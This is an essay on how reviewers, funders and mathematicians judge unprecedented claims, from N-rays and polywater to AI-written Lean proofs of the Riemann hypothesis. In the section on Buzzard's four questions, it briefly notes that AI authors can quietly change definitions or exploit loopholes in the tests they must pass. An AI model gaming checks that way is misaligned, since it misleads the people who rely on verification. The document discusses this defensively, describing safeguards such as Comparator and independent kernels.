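Suppose papers cited a certain pair together 20 times in a year, while shuffling gave an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The pair's z-score is then −3, which makes it unusual. The team measured a manuscript's novelty by its more unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of z) and its conventionality by its median pair, so one manuscript could score high on both.

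The journals accepted 32 per cent of the manuscripts overall, and accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. This preference came mainly from the editors, who sent novel manuscripts out for review more often. Among manuscripts that referees liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel fifth, and 18 points more often at *Cell*. Referees' recommendations hardly varied with novelty, except at the physics journals, where they slightly favoured it, and referees did not disagree more about novel manuscripts.

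Conventionality helped a manuscript's chances of acceptance more than novelty did. The journals' acceptance rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for the most conventional fifth of manuscripts than for the least conventional fifth, although editors at *Cell* preferred less conventional work. The manuscripts that did best generally added a few unusual combinations to an otherwise familiar literature.

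These findings have a serious gap. Teplitskiy and colleagues took most reference lists from published versions, so they had to leave out manuscripts that never reached print or that they could not trace. They were missing about half of *Cell*'s rejections. Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 conventional and 1,000 novel manuscripts, and accepts 300 of the first and 250 of the second. If half of the rejected conventional manuscripts later appear elsewhere, but only a third of the rejected novel ones do, the researchers will see this:

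| | Conventional | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 300 | 250 |
| Rejected but published elsewhere | 350 | 250 |
| True acceptance rate | 30% | 25% |
| Apparent acceptance rate | 46% | 50% |

Nobody knows whether novel manuscripts are harder to publish elsewhere after a rejection. If they are, the journal could seem to favour novelty while disfavouring it, because more of the novel manuscripts it rejected would be missing from the data. The team checked 2,778 *Cell* submissions for which it had the original files, and novelty at submission still predicted acceptance. But all of those manuscripts had also been published, so the check doesn't rule out this bias.

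Authors may also influence how reviewers see novelty. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2016 and 2021, and their reviewers' comments. Highly innovative papers received more positive evaluations when their authors used stronger promotional language. Since the journal had accepted all these papers, the finding does not show that such language helps a paper get accepted. But it does suggest that Dan Shechtman weakened his case with reviewers by hiding his discovery in his first manuscript.

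### Before and after the results

The studies of grants and journals can both be right, because grant panels judge ideas before anyone has tested them, whereas journal reviewers also see results. A grant panel therefore has to rely mostly on its prior. One good experiment can raise a low prior considerably, and a journal might reasonably publish a surprising result with odds of being right that no funder would accept for an untested idea. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased evaluators who like surprising ideas still select against them as proposals and for them as papers. An idea can only change people's beliefs if they start out doubting it, and a proposal has no results to persuade them.

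Campanario records that in 1980 an NIH committee rejected the geneticist Mario Capecchi's proposal to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because it saw only a vanishingly small chance that new DNA would find its matching sequence. By 1984 Capecchi had good evidence that the DNA could find its match, and he applied again. The same committee's reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

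NIH renewals do not fit this explanation well. Review panels can see several years of results, yet they still penalise risk. However, they are also judging a plan for more work, and the data do not show how much weight they give to the results and how much to the plan.

The studies may also disagree because they look at different degrees of novelty. At the medical school, the penalty fell almost entirely on the most novel proposals, and moderate novelty helped. Teplitskiy's most novel fifth is a much broader group than Wang's top 1 per cent. A few extremely novel manuscripts could fare badly at journals without much affecting the average for the top fifth.

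Rejection also does more harm before research is done than after. Applicants abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders reject, along with the line of research behind them, according to earlier work cited by both Boudreau and colleagues and Teplitskiy and colleagues. By contrast, 80 per cent of the manuscripts rejected by the three medical journals Siler studied were published elsewhere. Joshua Lederberg's view that arbitrary journals do little harm if other outlets exist therefore holds up fairly well for papers, but it applies less to scientists who have been rejected by their only likely funder.

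### Why unusual references are not unprecedented claims

Each of these teams had to replace "novel" and "successful" with something it could count.

| Study | What counts as novel or risky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together | Citations over 14 years |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Pairs of keywords that no earlier paper had combined | Evaluators' scores |
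| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Pairs of journals that papers seldom cite together | Acceptance by the journal |
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Four measures, including departure from earlier work | Renewal of the grant |

Counting combinations of cited journals doesn't measure whether a paper contradicts its field. A report of five-fold symmetry in an alloy could cite the same metallurgy and crystallography journals as the papers it overturns, and would then score as conventional. An economist's paper applying a standard statistical method to fish stocks might score as highly novel without surprising anyone. The count also doesn't show whether a claim is true. A paper on nuclear fusion at room temperature would probably cite electrochemistry alongside nuclear physics, and so score as highly novel.

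Teplitskiy and colleagues chose their measure partly because it agrees with people's judgements of which research is novel. This agreement is some reassurance for ordinary papers, but less for extremely novel ones. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) warns that conservative reviewers often struggle to appraise highly novel submissions, so a measure would need to be independent of reviewers' judgements in those cases.

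Citations are no better as a test of correctness, because they measure attention, which wrong papers can also attract. Allan Cormack published the mathematics behind the CT scanner in 1963 and 1964, and the two papers had received seven citations by 1973, six years before he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Well-founded criticism may not reduce a paper's citations either. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 critical letters published in prominent journals and found no evidence that a letter changed how often other scientists cited the paper it criticised.

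To measure false rejection directly, researchers would have to find the unprecedented claims among old submissions and check which were correct, but journals seldom give access to their submission records. Until someone does this, these studies can show at most whether reviewers dislike unfamiliar combinations. The evidence that reviewers dislike being contradicted comes from experiments like Mahoney's, in which referees rated the same method lower when its results went against their beliefs.

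### Do opponents have to die?

The physicist Max Planck doubted that evidence alone would win over scientists who opposed a new idea. He wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs "because its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, older scientists should accept new theories more slowly than younger ones, and fields should change when their leading figures die.

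In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether age affected how soon British scientists accepted the evolution of species after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Age made some difference, but it explained less than a tenth of the variation. Many older scientists changed their minds within ten years.

In 2019 Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested the second prediction by studying the deaths of more than 400 eminent life scientists who were still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published roughly 8 per cent more. Papers by these non-collaborators were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

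Chen and colleagues interpret research on the deaths of star scientists as showing that innovation often follows the loss of scholars who upheld established norms. This is plausible, but few of the scientists who died had held posts from which they could block rivals' papers or grants. Outsiders may have thought it unwise to compete with a star in that person's own field. The increase in outsiders' work after these deaths also shows only who entered the field, not whether anyone already there had changed their mind.

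The earlier cases only partly support Planck's view that opponents of a new scientific truth eventually die rather than change their minds. Linus Pauling never accepted quasicrystals, and Harold Jeffreys never accepted plate tectonics. But John Cahn changed his mind about quasicrystals, Martin Blaser changed his about Marshall's bacterium, and geologists adopted plate tectonics while Jeffreys was still alive.

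## When experts accept unprecedented claims that are wrong

Experts who change their minds easily also make mistakes. In the twentieth century, eminent scientists accepted reports of a form of radiation that does not exist, a new kind of water that was really contaminated ordinary water, and a worm that supposedly caused cancer. Many had seen what looked like good evidence, including successful replications by other laboratories.

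### N-rays

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a famous physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new radiation and named it N-rays after the city. He believed that almost everything emitted it except green wood and metal treated with ether or chloroform. Within a year, at least 30 papers had reported confirming the rays (Hines, 1996, *What Ever Happened to n-Rays*).

Observers detected N-rays by sitting in a dark room and judging whether a faint spark or glowing patch became slightly brighter. The American chemist Irving Langmuir described the weakness of this method in a 1953 talk, published as Langmuir (1968), *Pathological Science*. Experimenters checked that they could see a dim sheet of paper by moving a hand back and forth in front of it. The German physicist Pringsheim found that people who did not know where the paper was "saw" their hand just as well when it was behind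 the paper, because they knew where their hand was.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described his visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. An experimenter was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. He claimed to locate the spectrum's bright places to within a tenth of a millimetre, although the beam was about 3 millimetres wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter kept finding the bright places as before.

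Wood then asked the experimenter and his assistant to tell from the screen which way the prism faced. They got it wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Wood also secretly replaced a steel file, a supposed source of the rays, with a piece of wood, and the experimenter still saw a dim clock face brighten. The photographs, which seemed more objective, were also open to bias because the experimenter timed the exposures by hand and knew which image should come out brighter.

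The 30 confirmations were weak evidence because they used Blondlot's method, so the observers' expectations could produce the same artefact. Laboratories with more sophisticated methods found nothing. Blondlot's standing and the timing of his claim helped it. Physicists had discovered X-rays and several other radiations in the previous dozen years, so one more was easy to believe in. Hines adds that national pride may have played a part, since most of the confirmations were French and a German had discovered X-rays.

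Even a precise match with theory can result from the experimenters' expectations. In 1929 Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes, at Columbia University, reported that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain voltages, which matched the predictions of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom to a hundredth of a volt. Barnes counted faint flashes on a screen while an assistant set the voltage. When Langmuir visited, he had the assistant change the voltage without telling Barnes, and the counts were no longer related to the voltage. To save time, Davis and Barnes had been calculating the voltage at which each peak should occur and looking for it there. The match between Levine and Steinhardt's theory and Shechtman's diffraction pattern was much better evidence because the two were produced independently.

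### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found a liquid denser than water. Boris Deryagin, the director of a leading Moscow institute, took over the research. His team reported that the liquid froze at about −40 degrees and boiled at about 200. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) recounts that a Unilever laboratory in England confirmed these findings, and that the eminent British scientist J. D. Bernal called the liquid the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century.

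Many chemists objected that if Deryagin's liquid were the most stable form of water, as he believed, it should convert all the water it touched. But in June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an American expert who had built one of the country's two best spectrometers, published the liquid's infrared spectrum, a record of the wavelengths it absorbs that serves as a kind of fingerprint. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film*, his team compared it with 100,000 other spectra and concluded that the substance was new. They proposed that its molecules formed a honeycomb network and named it polywater.

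Lippincott's skill and his instrument deserved trust, but a spectrum that matches nothing in a catalogue can come from an uncatalogued mixture as well as from a new substance. Ordinary chemical analysis would have shown which it was if there had been enough polywater to test. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported that the world's supply would hardly fill a vodka glass.

*Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992) includes Denis Rousseau's account of how he exposed the polywater mistake as a young American chemist. When he pointed a laser at polywater, it turned to black char, which water cannot do. Chemists at Bell Labs then helped him find that his samples were up to 60 per cent sodium. Polywater's supporters agreed that his samples were contaminated but said theirs were not. Deryagin had said much the same when a Soviet colleague found fats in 25 of Deryagin's samples.

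Rousseau needed a test that did not depend on whose samples were cleaner. He made polywater from heavy water, in which deuterium atoms, twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen, take the place of the hydrogen. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly. For two atoms of masses m₁ and m₂ joined by the same bond, the frequency is proportional to

1 / √μ, where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Oxygen has a mass of 16, so the reduced mass μ is 0.94 with ordinary hydrogen and 1.78 with deuterium. If the spectrum came from hydrogen vibrating against oxygen, replacing the hydrogen with deuterium should have lowered its frequencies by about 27 per cent. The frequencies did not change, so water was not producing the spectrum.

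At a conference in 1970, Lippincott admitted that he was having trouble with impurities and with repeating his polywater results. Rousseau then wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt after a game of handball and found that the sweat's spectrum closely resembled polywater's. Organic matter had condensed on the fresh glass of the tubes in which polywater was made. He published this in January 1971, and nearly all research on polywater stopped. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that he had been wrong.

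The laboratories that confirmed polywater had followed the same recipe, which used freshly drawn capillary tubes. Their agreement showed that the recipe reliably produced a strange liquid, but it did not establish that the liquid was water.

### The arsenic bacterium

*A bacterium that can grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus* (Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues, 2011) described a microbe, GFAJ-1, from Mono Lake in California. The claim was surprising because all known life uses phosphorus in its DNA. It was not absurd at first sight, because arsenic lies directly below phosphorus in the periodic table and has a similar atomic radius (SSRL, *A Bacterium that can Grow by Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus*, 2010, a summary from a Stanford X-ray laboratory). It also suited astrobiologists, who hoped to find life with a different chemistry. NASA announced the result at a press conference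 in December 2010, when *Science* published the paper online.

All three referees were enthusiastic. Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013), a biochemist's blog post, reprints the openings of their reports, which *USA Today* obtained under freedom of information law. One called reviewing the paper "a rare pleasure" and wrote "Great job!" The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield, a leading critic of the paper, suggested in a comment on Why Evolution Is True's *Science finally retracts the 2010 "arsenic life" paper* (2025) that the referees may have known the analytic techniques but not basic microbiology. This is a guess, since nobody has published their names. If she is right, they could judge the instruments but not the preparation of the bacteria and their DNA, where the mistakes were made.

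The paper's evidence was how the bacteria grew and what their DNA contained. In a medium with no added phosphate, they grew only when given arsenate, the arsenic counterpart of phosphate. But the medium contained 3 to 4 micromoles of phosphate per litre as an impurity. Erb and colleagues reported in *GFAJ-1 is an arsenate-resistant, phosphate-dependent organism* (2012) that the bacterium could grow on 1.7 micromoles per litre but not on less than 0.3.

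Redfield also co-wrote *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012). The bacteria would not grow at all in the original medium, so the researchers added a nutrient. They then found that the bacteria grew equally well with and without arsenate. They suggested that an impurity in the original team's arsenate had supplied something similar to the added nutrient.

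Wolfe-Simon's team had estimated that arsenic replaced about 4 per cent of the phosphorus in the DNA, or one atom in 25. Redfield's team found a similar amount of arsenate in their own DNA, but three rinses with distilled water removed most of it, which had come from the growth medium. They also let the DNA stand for two months, because arsenic links should break quickly in water. If one link in 25 had contained arsenic, the DNA would have broken into tiny fragments, but it remained in pieces about 30,000 units long. To keep the DNA clean, they had wound it onto a glass rod, citing Avery's 1944 paper, which had also met the objection that its results came from contamination.

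The referees, *Science* and NASA wrongly accepted the claim, but most of the field never did. Criticism began at once, and the journal printed the paper in June 2011 alongside eight critical comments.

In July 2025 *Science* retracted the paper. The editors alleged no misconduct but said that they now retract papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. All 11 surviving authors disagreed, and ten of them signed a letter standing by their data and arguing that disputes about conclusions are a normal part of science. In Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025), one of the ten, Ariel Anbar, said that the authors had dealt with the charge of contamination in 2011, that the 2012 studies had not faithfully repeated their conditions, and that journals applying this standard would have to retract half the literature. Horizons'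 *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) reports that he has also conceded that the paper was "a little fuzzy", which allowed the media and some of the authors to push the claim too far.

The authors have a fair complaint about procedure, because the editors explained the contamination in a blog post that the authors had not seen and left it out of the retraction notice. The authors' scientific case is much weaker. Their 2011 reply came before the 2012 rinsing experiment and so could not address it, and a change of growth medium does not explain why the arsenate came off in water.

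Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics allow journals to retract papers for honest mistakes. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* in 2010, wants journals to do this more often so that other scientists do not waste their time. Why Evolution Is True argues for a warning label instead. In practice, a label and a retraction are fairly similar, since the paper is still online, marked as retracted.

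### A Nobel Prize for a mistake, and a quick rejection

The Danish pathologist Johannes Fibiger received the 1926 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for showing that a parasitic worm caused stomach cancer in rats. He had fed rats cockroaches that carried the worm's larvae and found growths in the rats' stomachs. The result fitted a popular theory that chronic irritation causes cancer, and it seemed to give researchers a way to produce cancer at will, which they badly wanted. But Fibiger's rats lived largely on bread and water, and a lack of vitamin A can change the stomach lining in ways that resemble cancer. Later experiments, including those of Hitchcock and Bell in 1952, indicated that the worm and the poor diet together had produced the growths, which were not cancers. A group of infected but well-fed rats would probably have revealed the problem.

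Cold fusion had similar advantages, but experts rejected it within months. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had fused deuterium nuclei at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Fleischmann was a distinguished scientist, and everyone wanted cheap, clean energy.

Other scientists could check the claim's consequences. Rousseau writes that the reported heat implied about 100 trillion fusions a second. About half of deuterium fusions release a neutron, and at that rate the neutrons would have killed everyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons reported about a billion times too few neutrons and proposed an unknown nuclear process to explain the difference. Other laboratories could not consistently reproduce the heat and found no neutrons above the natural background. One group spent more than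 five weeks in Pons's own laboratory without detecting any fusion products. Some laboratories found tritium, another possible product, but by June 1990 it had proved to be a contaminant in the palladium.

Physicists gave cold fusion a very low prior probability, as Harold Jeffreys had given continental drift. But they could also test it independently by looking for neutrons. A faulty heat measurement would not affect a neutron detector, so these experiments did not repeat the original error.

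### Testing Langmuir's signs

Langmuir used the term "pathological science" for cases in which honest researchers fool themselves, and he listed six signs of it. The table applies these signs to four wrong claims and, in the last two columns, to two correct ones.

| Sign | N-rays | Polywater | Arsenic bacterium | Cold fusion | Hand-washing | Quasi-crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause has the full effect, and a stronger one adds nothing | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Partly | No |
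| The effect is barely detectable or needs very many measurements | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Claims of great accuracy | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ad hoc answers to criticism | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support rises to about half, then fades away | Yes | Roughly | No | Unclear | No | No |

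N-rays show every sign on Langmuir's list, but he drew up the list partly from them. It works badly on the other cases. A doctor who used it in 1850 would have found more signs against Semmelweis's handwashing than a referee in 2010 would have found against the arsenic bacterium. Fibiger's claim about his worm would have shown almost none of the signs, because the worm's effects were easy to see and the theory behind the claim was respectable.

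Every unprecedented claim conflicts with accepted theory, so that conflict cannot show which claims are wrong. A large effect from a tiny cause is also an unreliable sign of error. Levy objected that the matter under a doctor's fingernails was too little to kill anyone, but bacteria multiply. When a listener pressed Langmuir on his criteria, he said that he would not rely on any single one, and contrasted his cases with Louis Pasteur's anthrax experiments, in which the result was right for all 25 animals. Such results are a good reason to trust large, clear effects, but small ones are not necessarily false. Another listener pointed out that the evidence for relativity included tiny shifts in the positions of stars near the Sun.

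People judging a result can learn more from its claimed accuracy if they ask whether the instrument could have achieved it. Blondlot's 3-millimetre beam could not show details a tenth of a millimetre apart. Fleischmann and Pons's evidence for neutrons included a gamma-ray line half as wide as the narrowest their detector could resolve. Neither of the correct claims has this fault, but neither do the wrong claims about polywater and the arsenic bacterium.

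People defending correct claims give ad hoc answers too, and so do critics. Semmelweis gave a new explanation almost every time deaths rose, and in the quasicrystal dispute the critic, Pauling, kept adjusting his theory. It matters more whether an answer leads to a test. After the October outbreak, Semmelweis made doctors wash between patients, which should have made no difference if he was wrong about living sources of infection. Wolfe-Simon's team suggested that proteins inside the cell might protect arsenic links from water, and Redfield's team could test this by purifying the DNA. Blondlot's colleagues blamed fatigue, which led to no test.

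Support rose and then faded for N-rays and, roughly, for polywater, but not for either of the correct claims. The arsenic bacterium doesn't fit this pattern, though, and the pattern is visible only afterwards. Langmuir accepted that it takes time to appear, and suggested watching how quickly a claim improves. Physicists were measuring the wavelengths of X-rays precisely within three or four years of the first reports that X-rays were waves. Quasicrystals also pass this test, since better alloys gave sharper diffraction spots, but continental drift would have failed it for 40 years.

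Rousseau condensed Langmuir's list and added the sign he considered most important, that the researcher avoids the experiment that could prove the claim wrong. Fleischmann and Pons did not run the obvious control with ordinary water. By contrast, Shechtman looked for twinned crystals on the afternoon of his discovery, and in Vienna the critic, Klein, was the one who protested against an inquiry into handwashing. This sign works better than any of Langmuir's six, but it would have missed some wrong claims. Wood's hosts let him test them, and Wolfe-Simon's team supplied the bacteria that Redfield used to refute them. The decisive experiment is also easier to recognise once someone has done it.

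### How one mistake leads to the other

The discovery of X-rays probably made physicists too ready to believe in N-rays. Experts who have been fooled become more skeptical, and their stricter threshold rejects more correct claims along with the false ones. Two of Lippincott's co-authors on polywater worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, whose review board later hesitated over Shechtman's paper because it feared "another polywater".

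The Allison effect was a supposed way to identify chemicals by how quickly their solutions responded to a magnetic field, which observers judged from faint changes in light. After hundreds of papers on it, Langmuir recalled, the American Chemical Society decided to accept no more. Despite this strict threshold, the society accepted one more wrong claim, because chemists had given Fred Allison, who had first reported the effect, secretly labelled solutions and he had identified them all. Langmuir could not explain this success, but he was sure that the effect did not exist.

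Authors can also become more cautious. Felisa Wolfe-Simon left science after fierce online attacks, some of them abusive. A young researcher with a strange result might decide it is safer to keep quiet, as the student with the five-fold diffraction pattern did.

Some extra caution is reasonable after accepting a false claim. Suppose a judge believes that artefacts produce a startling result in 2 per cent of cases where the claim is false, and raises this estimate to 10 per cent after being fooled. The highest possible likelihood ratio for a single report falls from 50 to 10. Two independent reports would then raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 9 per cent, instead of 71 per cent. This caution is justified for claims that share the weakness of the one she wrongly accepted, but not for all surprising claims. Polywater was a good reason to distrust tiny samples from freshly drawn glass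 tubes, but not the diffraction pattern of a metal.

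## AI proofs that mathematicians accept before they understand them

The scientists who accepted N-rays and polywater relied on observations that an artefact could produce. Mathematicians can ask for stronger evidence. If an author writes a proof as code, a program can check every step, and a judge need not trust the author or follow the argument. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, on this basis within about a day, although nobody could explain the whole proof.

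### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof, roughly, as one in which every step has been checked, nearly always by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for doing this. Its small kernel tests each step against a fixed set of rules, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

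Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort since 2024 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He warns that "checked in Lean" can mean much less than it seems to, especially when an AI system wrote the code. His Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask about such claims.

Buzzard first considers whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once, but other statements are much harder to check. A company called Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry.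 Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He writes that the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition will often make a true theorem false, and then no proof of it will pass, but a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove.

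His second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

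The third question is whether the code proves the intended statement. An author, human or not, can quietly change a definition, add an assumption or use a placeholder for a missing step. A program called Comparator looks for such changes. Finally, the proof might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, and AI systems sometimes find loopholes in the tests they have to pass. The best protection is to check the proof with several independently written kernels.

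A formal proof that passes all these tests is far stronger evidence than any single experiment. Suppose a judge thinks a newly announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, since people announce such proofs every year and almost all are wrong. An experiment with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise that chance to only 0.5 per cent. If a wrong proof had a one in a million chance of passing every check, the likelihood ratio would be a million, and passing would raise the chance to 99 per cent.

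The weakest check limits how strong the evidence can be, as an artefact does in an experiment. Suppose that one wrong claim in 1,000 came with a faulty definition that made the theorem provable. The likelihood ratio could then never exceed 1,000, and the judge's confidence in the claim would stay at about 9 per cent however many kernels accepted the proof. All the kernels would be checking the same faulty statement, so somebody has to read the definitions.

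### 17 million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments.

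*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises the four-page note that accompanied the claimed proof. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields by using polynomials that vanish to a high order at chosen points. These polynomials have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for a substitute. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version drafted with Claude exceeded 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it.

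The volunteers who develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through the questions Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

| Buzzard's question | What the volunteers found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | The theorem uses the definition in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
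| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate programs matched the theorem to Mathlib's definition |
| Does it exploit a bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

The most important safeguard was the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof existed. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his argument. Volunteers also combined the proof with earlier formal work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. They probably could not have done this if the formal statement had been badly flawed.

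Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they contain no bug that would let them accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert export of the proof being checked, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

The communities' statement may have been slightly early in listing Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, since Maier writes that that kernel's run was still going on the morning of 22 November. This makes little difference, because Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that by the evening of 20 November Lean's kernel had accepted all 175,187 files one by one, and two independently written kernels had accepted the whole export.

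Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic, and the announcement came a day after the company's shares began trading. In most fields, such a conflict of interest would be a good reason to trust a result less. It matters little here because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes without Anthropic's help.

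### What mathematicians said

None of the experts whose first reactions are on record called the proof wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions from 20 November, before the certification. Sutherland, who had compiled the code, spoke of "an historic moment". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Two other number theorists discussed what the new ideas might lead to if the proof held. According to Maier, Thomas Bloom of Manchester was more surprised by the 250,000 pages than by the claim. Buzzard was waiting for the Comparator run. A reporter for *Quanta* predicted that if the code passed, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

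Mathematicians largely accepted the proof before they understood it. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". In their statement, the communities looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof", which implies that nobody had explained them yet.

Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects it to accepted knowledge. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an odd case for this idea because it consists entirely of simple logical steps from accepted axioms, but has far too many for a person to follow. Geneticists mostly set aside Avery's finding about DNA when they lacked the steps connecting it to heredity, but mathematicians accepted Alpöge's result because a computer had checked every step.

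### A second proof on the same day

While the checks on Alpöge's code were running, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. The draft, written without AI, also claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had contacted him about problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models".

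Those messages left open whether the proof was correct. Vakil's note does not describe the problems, and many correct proofs have gaps in their first drafts that the author can repair. It is also not known what Conrad had found in his months of reading.

Even so, the form of each claim determined how people judged it. Masullo's draft was a conventional proof. An expert could hope to understand it, but only by spending months on a manuscript that might well be wrong, and would still not have been certain at the end. Alpöge's code was harder to read than the proofs journals consider, but it received a firm verdict first because it needed almost no expert attention beyond that of the few people who read the definitions.

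The two proofs also differed in their authors' positions and perhaps in whether they were right, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The comparison still suggests that AI is making both kinds of claim easier to judge, since readers with chatbots reported faults in 940 pages of advanced mathematics in less time than an editor usually takes to find a referee.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

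Most AI mathematics comes with weaker guarantees than Alpöge's proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, and about 45 per cent of them came with some Lean code. The company has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had any Lean code, because of a sign error.

It is tempting to conclude that the formal proofs kept errors out of the other papers. Perhaps they did, but three withdrawals cannot show it. If errors had been spread evenly over all 722 papers, the chance that three faulty ones would all fall among the 55 per cent without code is

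0.55³ ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. Since the same sign error affected all three, they may amount to a single mistake, which makes the evidence weaker still.

Buzzard also found that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13 per cent) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, though Buzzard thinks that result is already impressive. OpenAI supplied the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it covered every main theorem, but a reader could easily assume that verified code guarantees the paper's result. Judges who assume this risk accepting a false claim because of their own shortcut, since Lean checks only what the code contains.

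In November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet asked his four questions about many of the October results. He had no reason to expect any of them to fail. A judge using the verdicts in this report's first section would call those papers unproven for now, and could not fairly call them false.

### When the code and the paper prove different things

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It released a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not match. Even if the code proves the paper's main theorem, it may do so by a different argument.

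Their simplest example shows how this can happen. Take the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

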